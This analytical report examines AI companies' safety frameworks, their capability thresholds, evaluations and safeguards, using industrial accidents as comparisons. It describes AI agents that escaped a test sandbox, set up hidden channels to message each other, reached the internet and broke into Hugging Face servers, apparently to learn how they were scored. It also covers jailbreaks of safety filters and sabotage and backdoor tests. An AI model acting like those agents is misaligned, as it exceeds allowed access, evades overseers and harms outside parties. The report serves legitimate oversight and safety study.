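| Cedar | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 9% |

Birch has poor safeguards, but it notices danger and stops, so it averts most of the harm. Cedar has excellent safeguards that its tests almost never trigger. A customer who compared their scores would think the two companies equally careful. The exact percentages depend on the formula's assumptions, but whatever those assumptions are, an average can't show whether the missing part is one that the others need.

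xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall. xAI has thresholds and scored above the median in risk analysis, but it got only 5% for treatment. NVIDIA did better on treatment and governance, and its policy has conditions for halting development, but METR found no capability thresholds in it. The overall scores don't show that the two companies would need to make nearly opposite changes to improve.

### Changes in 2026

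The percentages above are SaferAI's scores for companies' 2025 frameworks and are not a current ranking. Several companies have since replaced their frameworks. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, but the company had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The Future of Life Institute's own grades are more recent. A panel of seven experts gave each company a letter grade in six areas, including safety frameworks. The table compares the latest framework grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

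| Company | Framework as of June 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | C+ | C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | D+ | D |
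| Z.ai | None | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | F | F |
| Mistral | None | Not graded | F |

The ranking at the top is similar to SaferAI's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers did the grading. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, which may explain why Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, scored only slightly below xAI, which has one. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

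Small changes in these grades may not mean much, because the panel gained a member between the two editions. But Anthropic's grade rose even though the company had already dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, a change that one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the group and credited its provisions for outside review. A framework's overall grade can therefore rise while one of its most important parts gets weaker.

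Meta's new framework now also covers loss of control and describes its threat scenarios more fully. Google DeepMind has added a lower tier of capability levels for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. Its reviewers were still unsure which body inside the company could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

The institute doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon. In December 2025, their policies covered much the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that does AI research. Microsoft's policy sorts models into four levels of risk, from low to critical, and includes all nine of METR's elements. Amazon's policy lacks only the conditions for halting development.

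New versions of a framework sometimes contain less than old ones. When xAI revised its draft framework in August 2025, it changed "would" to "may" in many places and replaced a promise to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it might do so. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils that could be responsible for safety decisions, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes, and outsiders can't tell whether they reflect what the companies had learned. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, so critics could at least dispute its reasons.

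## Evaluations without thresholds, and thresholds that cannot be measured

Most published frameworks include both tests and capability thresholds, but these protect people only if the tests correspond to the thresholds. A test result doesn't oblige a developer to do anything unless there is a threshold to compare it with, and a developer can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold that no test can measure. Even the companies with the highest-scoring frameworks have both problems.

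### Results that oblige nobody to act

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, along with a report on the model's tests and safeguards, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Only some of the results in the report changed what the company had to do.

OpenAI had set pass marks on three hacking tests: a set of professional-level puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and a series of attacks on a simulated network. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI therefore treated it as High for cybersecurity, the first model it had launched at that level, and applied the matching safeguards.

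The sabotage results had no such effect. Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to corrupt another AI model, for instance by planting a backdoor in it. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the best of ten attempts at each task, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor. It also did better than human experts in machine learning. OpenAI's framework requires the safeguards on a High model to withstand any ability to undermine them that testers discover, but it doesn't give a score at which this ability becomes a problem, so nobody can tell from the framework whether 0.88 was acceptable.

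Without a threshold, a developer can decide what counts as a bad result after seeing the result. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They found 14 partial jailbreaks and six universal ones, which worked on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute found another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its testers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the launch, because of their nature and because the filter was only one of several safeguards. That may well have been right, but the company didn't say how many jailbreaks would have delayed the launch, so readers can't tell whether even 60 would have.

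Anthropic has tested its models' hacking skills for years without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, note that the company's old scaling policy listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment". The February 2026 version dropped cyber operations without explanation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 nevertheless has a chapter of cyber tests, covering websites, cryptography, networks and more. Anthropic can still respond to an alarming result, but its scaling policy doesn't require it to.

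### What outside readers can still learn

An evaluation result that can't change the developer's decision has no value for that decision, but it can still be useful to other people. Similarly, an email security policy set only to monitor lets a company see forged messages but doesn't block them.

For example, Apollo pointed out that its sabotage scores may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do much damage. The scores matter beyond OpenAI because Anthropic's policy recommends that developers argue that their models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, and it accepts that early versions of the argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". A reader who has seen the scores has reason to expect more from such an argument.

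The published details also help readers avoid overinterpreting the results. Apollo's tasks were short, ran in a sandbox and included explicit instructions to commit sabotage. They didn't test whether the model could hide its sabotage from people watching for it.

Some testing does good directly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in other companies' software and planned to report them so they could be fixed.

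Publishing the scores also makes it harder to set a convenient threshold later. If OpenAI introduced a sabotage threshold of 0.9 next year, anyone could look up the old score and ask why the threshold was just above it.

### Thresholds in undefined words

Many companies do set thresholds, but in words that reasonable people could interpret differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of the twelve frameworks, gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions attached. Under SaferAI's standard, each threshold should have a measurable indicator of the danger and a second indicator that shows whether the safeguards are good enough.

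OpenAI's High threshold for biology is more carefully worded than most. It specifies the user (a novice) and the goal (a known threat), and it sets the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging the model's help. But the help has to be "meaningful", and OpenAI doesn't define that word.

Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a laboratory task with the model and 100 without it. If 15 succeed with the model and 10 without, one evaluator could say that the model raised the success rate by half, and another could say that it made no difference to 95% of the volunteers. A third could point out that a gap this small often arises by chance. All three would be right, and the threshold wouldn't settle whether the help was meaningful.

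The tests OpenAI uses are less direct than that trial. All the models in the GPT-5.3-Codex card scored below the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about fixing laboratory protocols, but above the median expert's 22% on questions about fixing virology experiments. Neither result shows how much a novice could do with a model's help.

OpenAI regards passing all three of its hacking tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the tests leave out things like a well-defended target. It admitted that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but it applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule it out.

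The company did the same with Astra, the more powerful model that it later designated Critical for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It didn't conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until September 1, so it tightened its controls more than three weeks earlier than if it had waited for a firm conclusion. A threshold can therefore be useful even if no test can prove that a model has crossed it, as long as the developer treats an unclear result as a reason to act.

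### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement looks much easier to measure than whether help is meaningful, because it compares two lengths of time. A model reaches the threshold if it causes a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

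*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this threshold isn't measurable either, because OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare one release with another or specified how many months are "several". These criticisms are fair, since a company that releases small updates every few weeks can choose which of them add up to a generation. Still, the threshold is clearer than most, because disputes about it would at least be about dates and test scores.

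More seriously, the threshold comes late. If "several months" means three, the company will have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time a model meets the condition. OpenAI calls this condition a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which should give an earlier warning. But OpenAI attaches no number to the leading indicator, so the indicator it can measure better comes too late to prevent the acceleration.

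The essay suggests halting when an independent body finds that AI models can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months. METR measures this kind of time horizon. This trigger would be clearer and could come earlier, but it would be expensive to test because someone would have to build many two-month tasks and measure how long skilled people take to do them.

### Tests that Claude outgrew

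The test for a threshold can also stop working as models improve. An evaluation is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes a capable model from a dangerous one.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for AI research. Under its old policy, a model reached the next level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The tests included making low-level code run faster, training a language model and writing a compiler. A model that failed these tasks couldn't do a researcher's whole job, but passing them didn't show that it could, because the job also involves choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong.

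By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 performed too well for this method to work. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis on LessWrong, one experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a 100-fold threshold. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

Most of the automated tests were saturated, so Anthropic surveyed its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on this survey of 16 people.

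A survey is a reasonable way to answer this question. The threshold concerns a particular job at Anthropic, and people who work there and use the model every day may give a better answer than a coding test would. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and all said no, as many as one in six of their colleagues could plausibly have said yes. A bigger survey would fix that, but not the respondents' shared interest in the answer, since crossing a threshold can burden their employer. A survey also needs a pass mark as much as a coding test does. Without one, it would be unclear whether three yes answers out of 16 meant the model had crossed the threshold.

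In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing safeguards, but thought the company's system for deciding this had broken down. He also thought every other company's system was worse. He argued that if a model aces every test for a property, the developer should either presume the model has that property or get better tests.

This is roughly how OpenAI treated its hacking tests. Anthropic could correctly reply that its research tests were only meant to rule the capability out, so passing them doesn't show that a model has it. But once models saturated the tests, the results provided no evidence of safety, and all the reassurance had to come from elsewhere. METR, at least, had some evidence of its own, including measurements of how long a task various Claude models could complete.

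### How Anthropic changed the threshold

Later that month, Anthropic replaced the threshold. Its old policy had two thresholds for AI research, the lower one for an entry-level researcher and the higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one and defined it as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had promised that once a model reached the lower threshold, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It no longer makes that promise, although it recommends something similar for the whole industry at the new threshold.

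The old evidence also applied to the new threshold. A model that can't do an entry-level researcher's job presumably can't double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic used this argument to conclude that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The argument is sound until a model can do the entry-level job. Anthropic will then need a way to measure how far that model is from the higher threshold, which the old tests won't provide.

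Version 3.4, from July 2026, is more specific. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Anthropic calculates what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If better algorithms and more computing power normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would improve them 81-fold, because two years of normal progress would happen in one. Over three months, models would improve threefold rather than about 1.7-fold. A company that could measure progress accurately might notice the difference fairly quickly.

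Deciding what caused the acceleration is harder. Anthropic has to compare the current rate of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and the more research AI does, the older the data for that comparison will be. New chips or rapid hiring could also speed up progress. The policy allows for this by requiring only that automation be a plausible explanation, which helps prevent the company from waiting for proof but leaves plenty of room for judgement. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder requirements. The entry-level researcher threshold was an earlier example.

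Another way to manage without a good test is to compare a new model with an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This saves a lot of work when a release is a small step. But if Anthropic misjudged the more capable model, it will also have misjudged every model it clears by comparison.

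### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex caused a public dispute about what to do when a safeguard depends on a capability that nobody can properly measure. Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken California's Senate Bill 53, which had required large developers to follow their frameworks since January, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

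The complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from doing things like deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have such safeguards in place for "large-scale internal deployment" when a model reaches High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the Midas Project saw no sign that the company had applied the safeguards.

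OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded in its system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework's description of the risk mentions a model that might escape monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But that condition is missing from the list of required safeguards, where an employee would look to find out what to do. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project has the better argument on the wording alone, though OpenAI may well have intended the text to be read its way.

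If OpenAI's reading is correct, the company had to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this. It relied instead on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of its own experts.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of long, multi-stage cyberattacks. But OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw that it was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

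OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability, although it couldn't prove this, but it also assumed without proof that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A company that assumed the model had both capabilities would have put the safeguards in place.

When a safeguard is required only if a model has two capabilities, evaluators are also more likely to miss that it is required. If they recognize dangerous hacking ability 90% of the time and long-range autonomy only 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will recognize both in 27% of the models that have both. In the earlier formula for harm averted, the hacking evaluation would lose most of its value because the rule also depends on the much less reliable autonomy evaluation.

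The dispute mattered in practice because OpenAI didn't claim to have adequate safeguards. It monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and admitted that this wouldn't prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for internal deployment. Six months later, while revising the framework, OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and introducing alignment safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

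### The Buncefield explosion

Other industries have had accidents because they set a clear limit but had no working way to detect when it was reached. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London and caused a huge explosion. *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulator, the Competent Authority, explains what went wrong.

Everyone knew the tank could hold 6 million litres. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room and would set off three alarms as the tank filled. If those failed, a separate switch near the top would close the valves automatically.

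The tank began filling on a Saturday evening. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the screen showed a steady level while the petrol kept rising. The alarms depended on the gauge, so they never sounded. The staff usually relied on the alarms to tell them when to act, and didn't notice the level rising.

The switch didn't work either. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the right position, but the contractor who installed it apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and left it off. The staff tested the switch periodically, and after each test they left the lever loose, so it could drop into a position where the switch was useless. Petrol began to spill at 5:37. By the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 6:00, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

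A saturated evaluation is like the stuck gauge, because its reading stays the same while the model's abilities keep growing. AI developers have a harder problem in one way, since they don't know exactly where the danger begins. But a score at the top of its scale is easier to notice than a gauge that has stopped halfway, and Anthropic acknowledged that its tests were saturated.

At Buncefield, the gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, who never properly identified the cause. The supervisors didn't record the failures in the defect log, so the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. The regulators concluded that managers should monitor the reliability of the equipment that safety depends on. An AI developer could do the same by recording when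 each evaluation stops being informative and deciding in advance what evidence will replace it.

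## Safeguards left undefined or applied to only some models

Once a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it must know which safeguards are required and apply them wherever it uses the model. Few frameworks explain what the safeguards must achieve. A developer can also have good safeguards but not apply them to the model that needs them, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its models broke into another company's systems.

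### What the "then" side needs

The "then" side of an if-then rule needs a named safeguard, a standard it must meet, and evidence that meeting the standard keeps the risk acceptable.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five current practices: filtering the training data, further training (for instance, to refuse dangerous requests), monitoring, access controls and testing before release. A company can promise one of these without defining it. "Monitoring", for example, could mean a system that reads every conversation or an employee who samples a few each week.

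The standard determines how well the safeguard has to work, and Stelling and colleagues recommend justifying the standard with a model of how the harm would happen. Suppose a developer expects 40 people a year to try seriously to build a biological weapon with its model's help. It estimates that one in 100 would succeed if the model helped them freely, and that none would succeed otherwise. Without a filter, the developer would expect 0.4 successful attacks a year. If it will accept no more than 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, the filter has to stop 95% of the people who try.

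The developer can then test the filter with red teamers as skilled as the likely attackers. If 59 of them try independently and all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the filter stops at least 95% of attackers, because a weaker filter would have less than a 5% chance of producing that result (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048).

The calculation no longer holds if attackers share what they learn. One universal jailbreak posted online could let all 40 attackers through, so the developer would also have to show that it could notice and fix a jailbreak quickly. The estimate of 40 is also a guess, but an outsider who thought the real number was 400 could dispute it and work out how much stronger the filter would need to be.

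Nobody can do this with the twelve frameworks SaferAI studied, since none of them gives an acceptable probability of severe harm.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, introduced Safeguards Reports, which explain how the company designs safeguards and checks that they work. These are separate from its reports on what a model can do, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both together. This is a sensible arrangement, but the group still needs a standard for judging the safeguards.

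### Safeguards to be decided later

Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. For loss of control, most describe open research directions.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before it was needed. It wrote a detailed standard for ASL-3 but never a full one for the levels above. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that a more dangerous level of biological capability would probably require ASL-4 safeguards, and that details would follow. In its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, it instead asked developers to argue that their models are safe.

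As a result of this change, Anthropic's current policy promises weaker safeguards than it recommends to the industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons, the company plans protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry protect such a model well enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably require security around Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND.

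### The case against writing detailed rules early

Anthropic defends leaving safeguards undefined on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough to specify the right ones for much more capable models. A developer that had specified refusal training as its main protection in 2023 would have committed to a method that jailbreaks regularly defeat. When that rule took effect, the developer would have to follow a bad rule or break its commitment.

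That is a good argument against naming a particular tool years in advance, but a weaker one against setting a standard. Anthropic itself aims to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. It can set that goal without knowing what its filters will look like, and later check whether the red team has met it.

Stelling and colleagues also doubt that AI developers can wait and learn from accidents, as older industries did. Some possible harms are irreversible, and capabilities may improve faster than anyone can build protections. They therefore recommend specifying safeguards early.

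How early a developer needs to define a safeguard probably depends on how long it takes to put in place. A developer can retrain a filter in weeks, but may need years to secure a data centre against a foreign intelligence service. The argument for defining safeguards later is therefore least convincing for security, where a late decision can leave no time to build what the rule requires.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

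When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it had already defined a capability threshold and had the protections it required, called ASL-3, ready. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for all its earlier models. It hadn't established that Opus 4 reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people who drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic launched the model with the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

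It could do this because it had already done most of the work. Its written standard required it to show, through red-teaming, that realistic attackers were very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. To meet the standard, it had built classifiers, smaller AI models that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. In tests published early in 2025, a version of these classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while using about 24% more computing.

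The security measures included more than 100 controls, one of which limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give the security team a better chance of noticing.

A developer that has safeguards ready can also act on weaker evidence of danger, because using them gives up less than holding the model back. In the earlier example, the developer should have held its model back if the chance of danger was above one in six. Suppose it now has safeguards that reduce the benefit of release by 0.1 and prevent 90% of the harm. Releasing with safeguards is worth 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. This is better than releasing without them whenever the chance of danger is above about one in 54.

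On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended its policy to narrow the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Such theft is very hard to stop, and Anthropic may have been right that the old standard was too demanding. But outsiders would have found the change easier to trust if the company had made it a year earlier. They could at least see that the standard had changed, because it was in writing.

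The ASL-3 protections remain in use. Anthropic has promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version and to keep looking for new jailbreaks through red-teaming and bug bounties. Later safeguards can therefore be compared with a minimum, even though Anthropic never wrote the higher standards.

### Safeguards that don't cover every use

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it launched the same day. Limiting coverage this way makes sense if the company has judged both models correctly, but a mistake could leave a dangerous model without those safeguards.

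The share of dangerous behaviour a monitor catches is roughly its detection rate multiplied by the share of that behaviour that occurs where it runs. A monitor that detects 95% of dangerous behaviour where it runs, and runs on 80% of a company's model use, will catch 76% of the total if the behaviour is spread evenly. If half the dangerous behaviour occurs in the other 20%, the monitor will catch less than 48%, so the company will miss most of it despite monitoring most of its model use.

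Danger is increasingly likely to arise inside the company developing a model. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that risks were now emerging during development itself. Tests of hacking ability are an obvious concern, because the developer asks the model to attack systems and removes some of its usual restraints.

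### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. It ran the models as agents, which can use tools and take many steps without human direction. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

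An unreleased OpenAI research model was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model of about the same size, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a few employees used it.

The tasks gave persistent agents many opportunities to cause trouble. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were impossible. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service, and then a way to reach the internet. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

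OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. They could already produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

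Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A few refused, including one that wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical."

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, after an alert about strange activity on its own network, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably the attackers. California sued OpenAI over the attack that November.

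METR's account is the best outside evidence about the agents' behaviour, but the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warned that these AI readers were often unreliable. They also didn't check OpenAI's report or its planned repairs, so the evidence about why the safeguards failed comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Why the existing safeguards didn't stop it

OpenAI had most of the parts it needed, but they didn't work together for this model.

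| Part | What OpenAI had | What happened with the research model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | A demanding test of hacking ability | The break-in happened during the test |
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for cybersecurity | Many of the safeguards due at High applied only before release, and OpenAI didn't plan to release the model |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | OpenAI didn't run them on these evaluations |
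| Protections for commercial models | Filters, instructions to stay within bounds, and automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI left them off during the test |
| Security alerts | Tools that watched the internal network | Staff received alerts in June and early July, but testing continued or resumed |

The monitoring gap is the hardest to excuse because OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, and most of its employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI overhauled the system after learning what had gone wrong, but the agents discussed their plans so openly that even a mediocre monitor might have detected them.

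Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the gap to the company having underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Together, these explanations describe a common-cause failure, because a company that allocates monitoring by expected risk will tend to leave out a model it has underestimated.

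OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans" only if a model reaches the Critical level. At the High level, safeguards against misuse are due only before external release, so a model that OpenAI never releases might never need them.

OpenAI had a better reason for leaving its commercial protections off. A filter that blocks hacking, or an instruction to behave cautiously, would make a model look less capable than it is and defeat the purpose of the test. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes that the protections on its commercial models at the time would have prevented the incident. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses for its commercial coding agent cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level.

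The reason for turning off filters during a test doesn't extend to monitoring, because a monitor can watch a model without blocking anything. A sensible rule would let a developer turn off filters for a test only if it strengthened monitoring and isolation at the same time.

A more detailed framework might not have prevented the sandbox escape. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and given it no direct internet access, so it would have satisfied a rule that simply required isolation. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in one shared service. This supports Anthropic's warning about detailed rules, but a standard that specified the required result could have exposed the weakness. For example, OpenAI now designs its controls so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. Anyone applying that standard in June would have asked what would happen if the shared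 service failed.

OpenAI also had several chances to intervene even without the missing monitor. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. Staff traced the June 27 alert to agents using the message board but let the test continue. After the agents' activity crashed the service on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it and closed some of the holes, but the leaders handling the problem didn't realize the message board existed. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board.

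### Bhopal's disconnected safety systems

The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, is a much deadlier example of safety equipment that existed but wasn't working where it was needed. On the night of December 2, water entered a tank at a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate. The water set off a reaction that heated the tank until highly toxic gas escaped over the city, killing thousands of people.

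The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the methyl isocyanate cold, which would have slowed the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. It had a scrubber to neutralize escaping gas, but operators had put it on standby in October when the plant stopped making the chemical. It had a flare tower to burn the gas off, but workers had removed a corroded section of the pipe leading to it and hadn't replaced it. Workers sprayed water at the gas, but the jets didn't reach high enough.

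An inspector with a checklist could have ticked off every one of these systems. Some of the decisions to shut them down may have seemed reasonable separately, since a plant less obviously needs a scrubber when it isn't making a chemical. But the tank at Bhopal was still full. Similarly, OpenAI's research model was still running, although a model that isn't going on sale less obviously needs the safeguards for customers.

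The comparison has limits. Bhopal's managers had neglected the plant for some time, whereas OpenAI's monitors were working well elsewhere in the company. Bhopal's scrubber and flare were also probably too small to handle that much gas, so repairing them might not have prevented the disaster. Still, both companies would have benefited from a current list of which protections were off and a limit on how many could be off at once.

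### Closing the monitoring gap

After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluation. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools.

The new system first uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system can therefore check every token without always running the investigators, which need more computing power.

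OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing. If running the monitored models took up 40% of the company's computing, monitoring would add 8% to the total. That would still be expensive, which helps explain why OpenAI hadn't monitored everything before.

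The coverage rule still depends on OpenAI's judgement of how capable a model is, and the company could underestimate another model. But comparing a new model with Sol should be easier than deciding whether it has crossed an abstract threshold, and the research model in the July incident was about Sol's size. OpenAI could reduce the remaining risk by also monitoring models somewhat less capable than Sol.

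OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. On June 27, the test continued because staff decided that stopping it wasn't necessary. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They are therefore expected to pause if they are still unsure, just as uncertainty was a reason to apply the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4.

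A response within an hour would probably have been fast enough in July, since OpenAI found that the agents took almost 13 hours to go from first gaining access to a Hugging Face server to having broad control of several groups of servers. Faster models would leave less time, and OpenAI is working on a system to end evaluations automatically if alerted staff don't respond.

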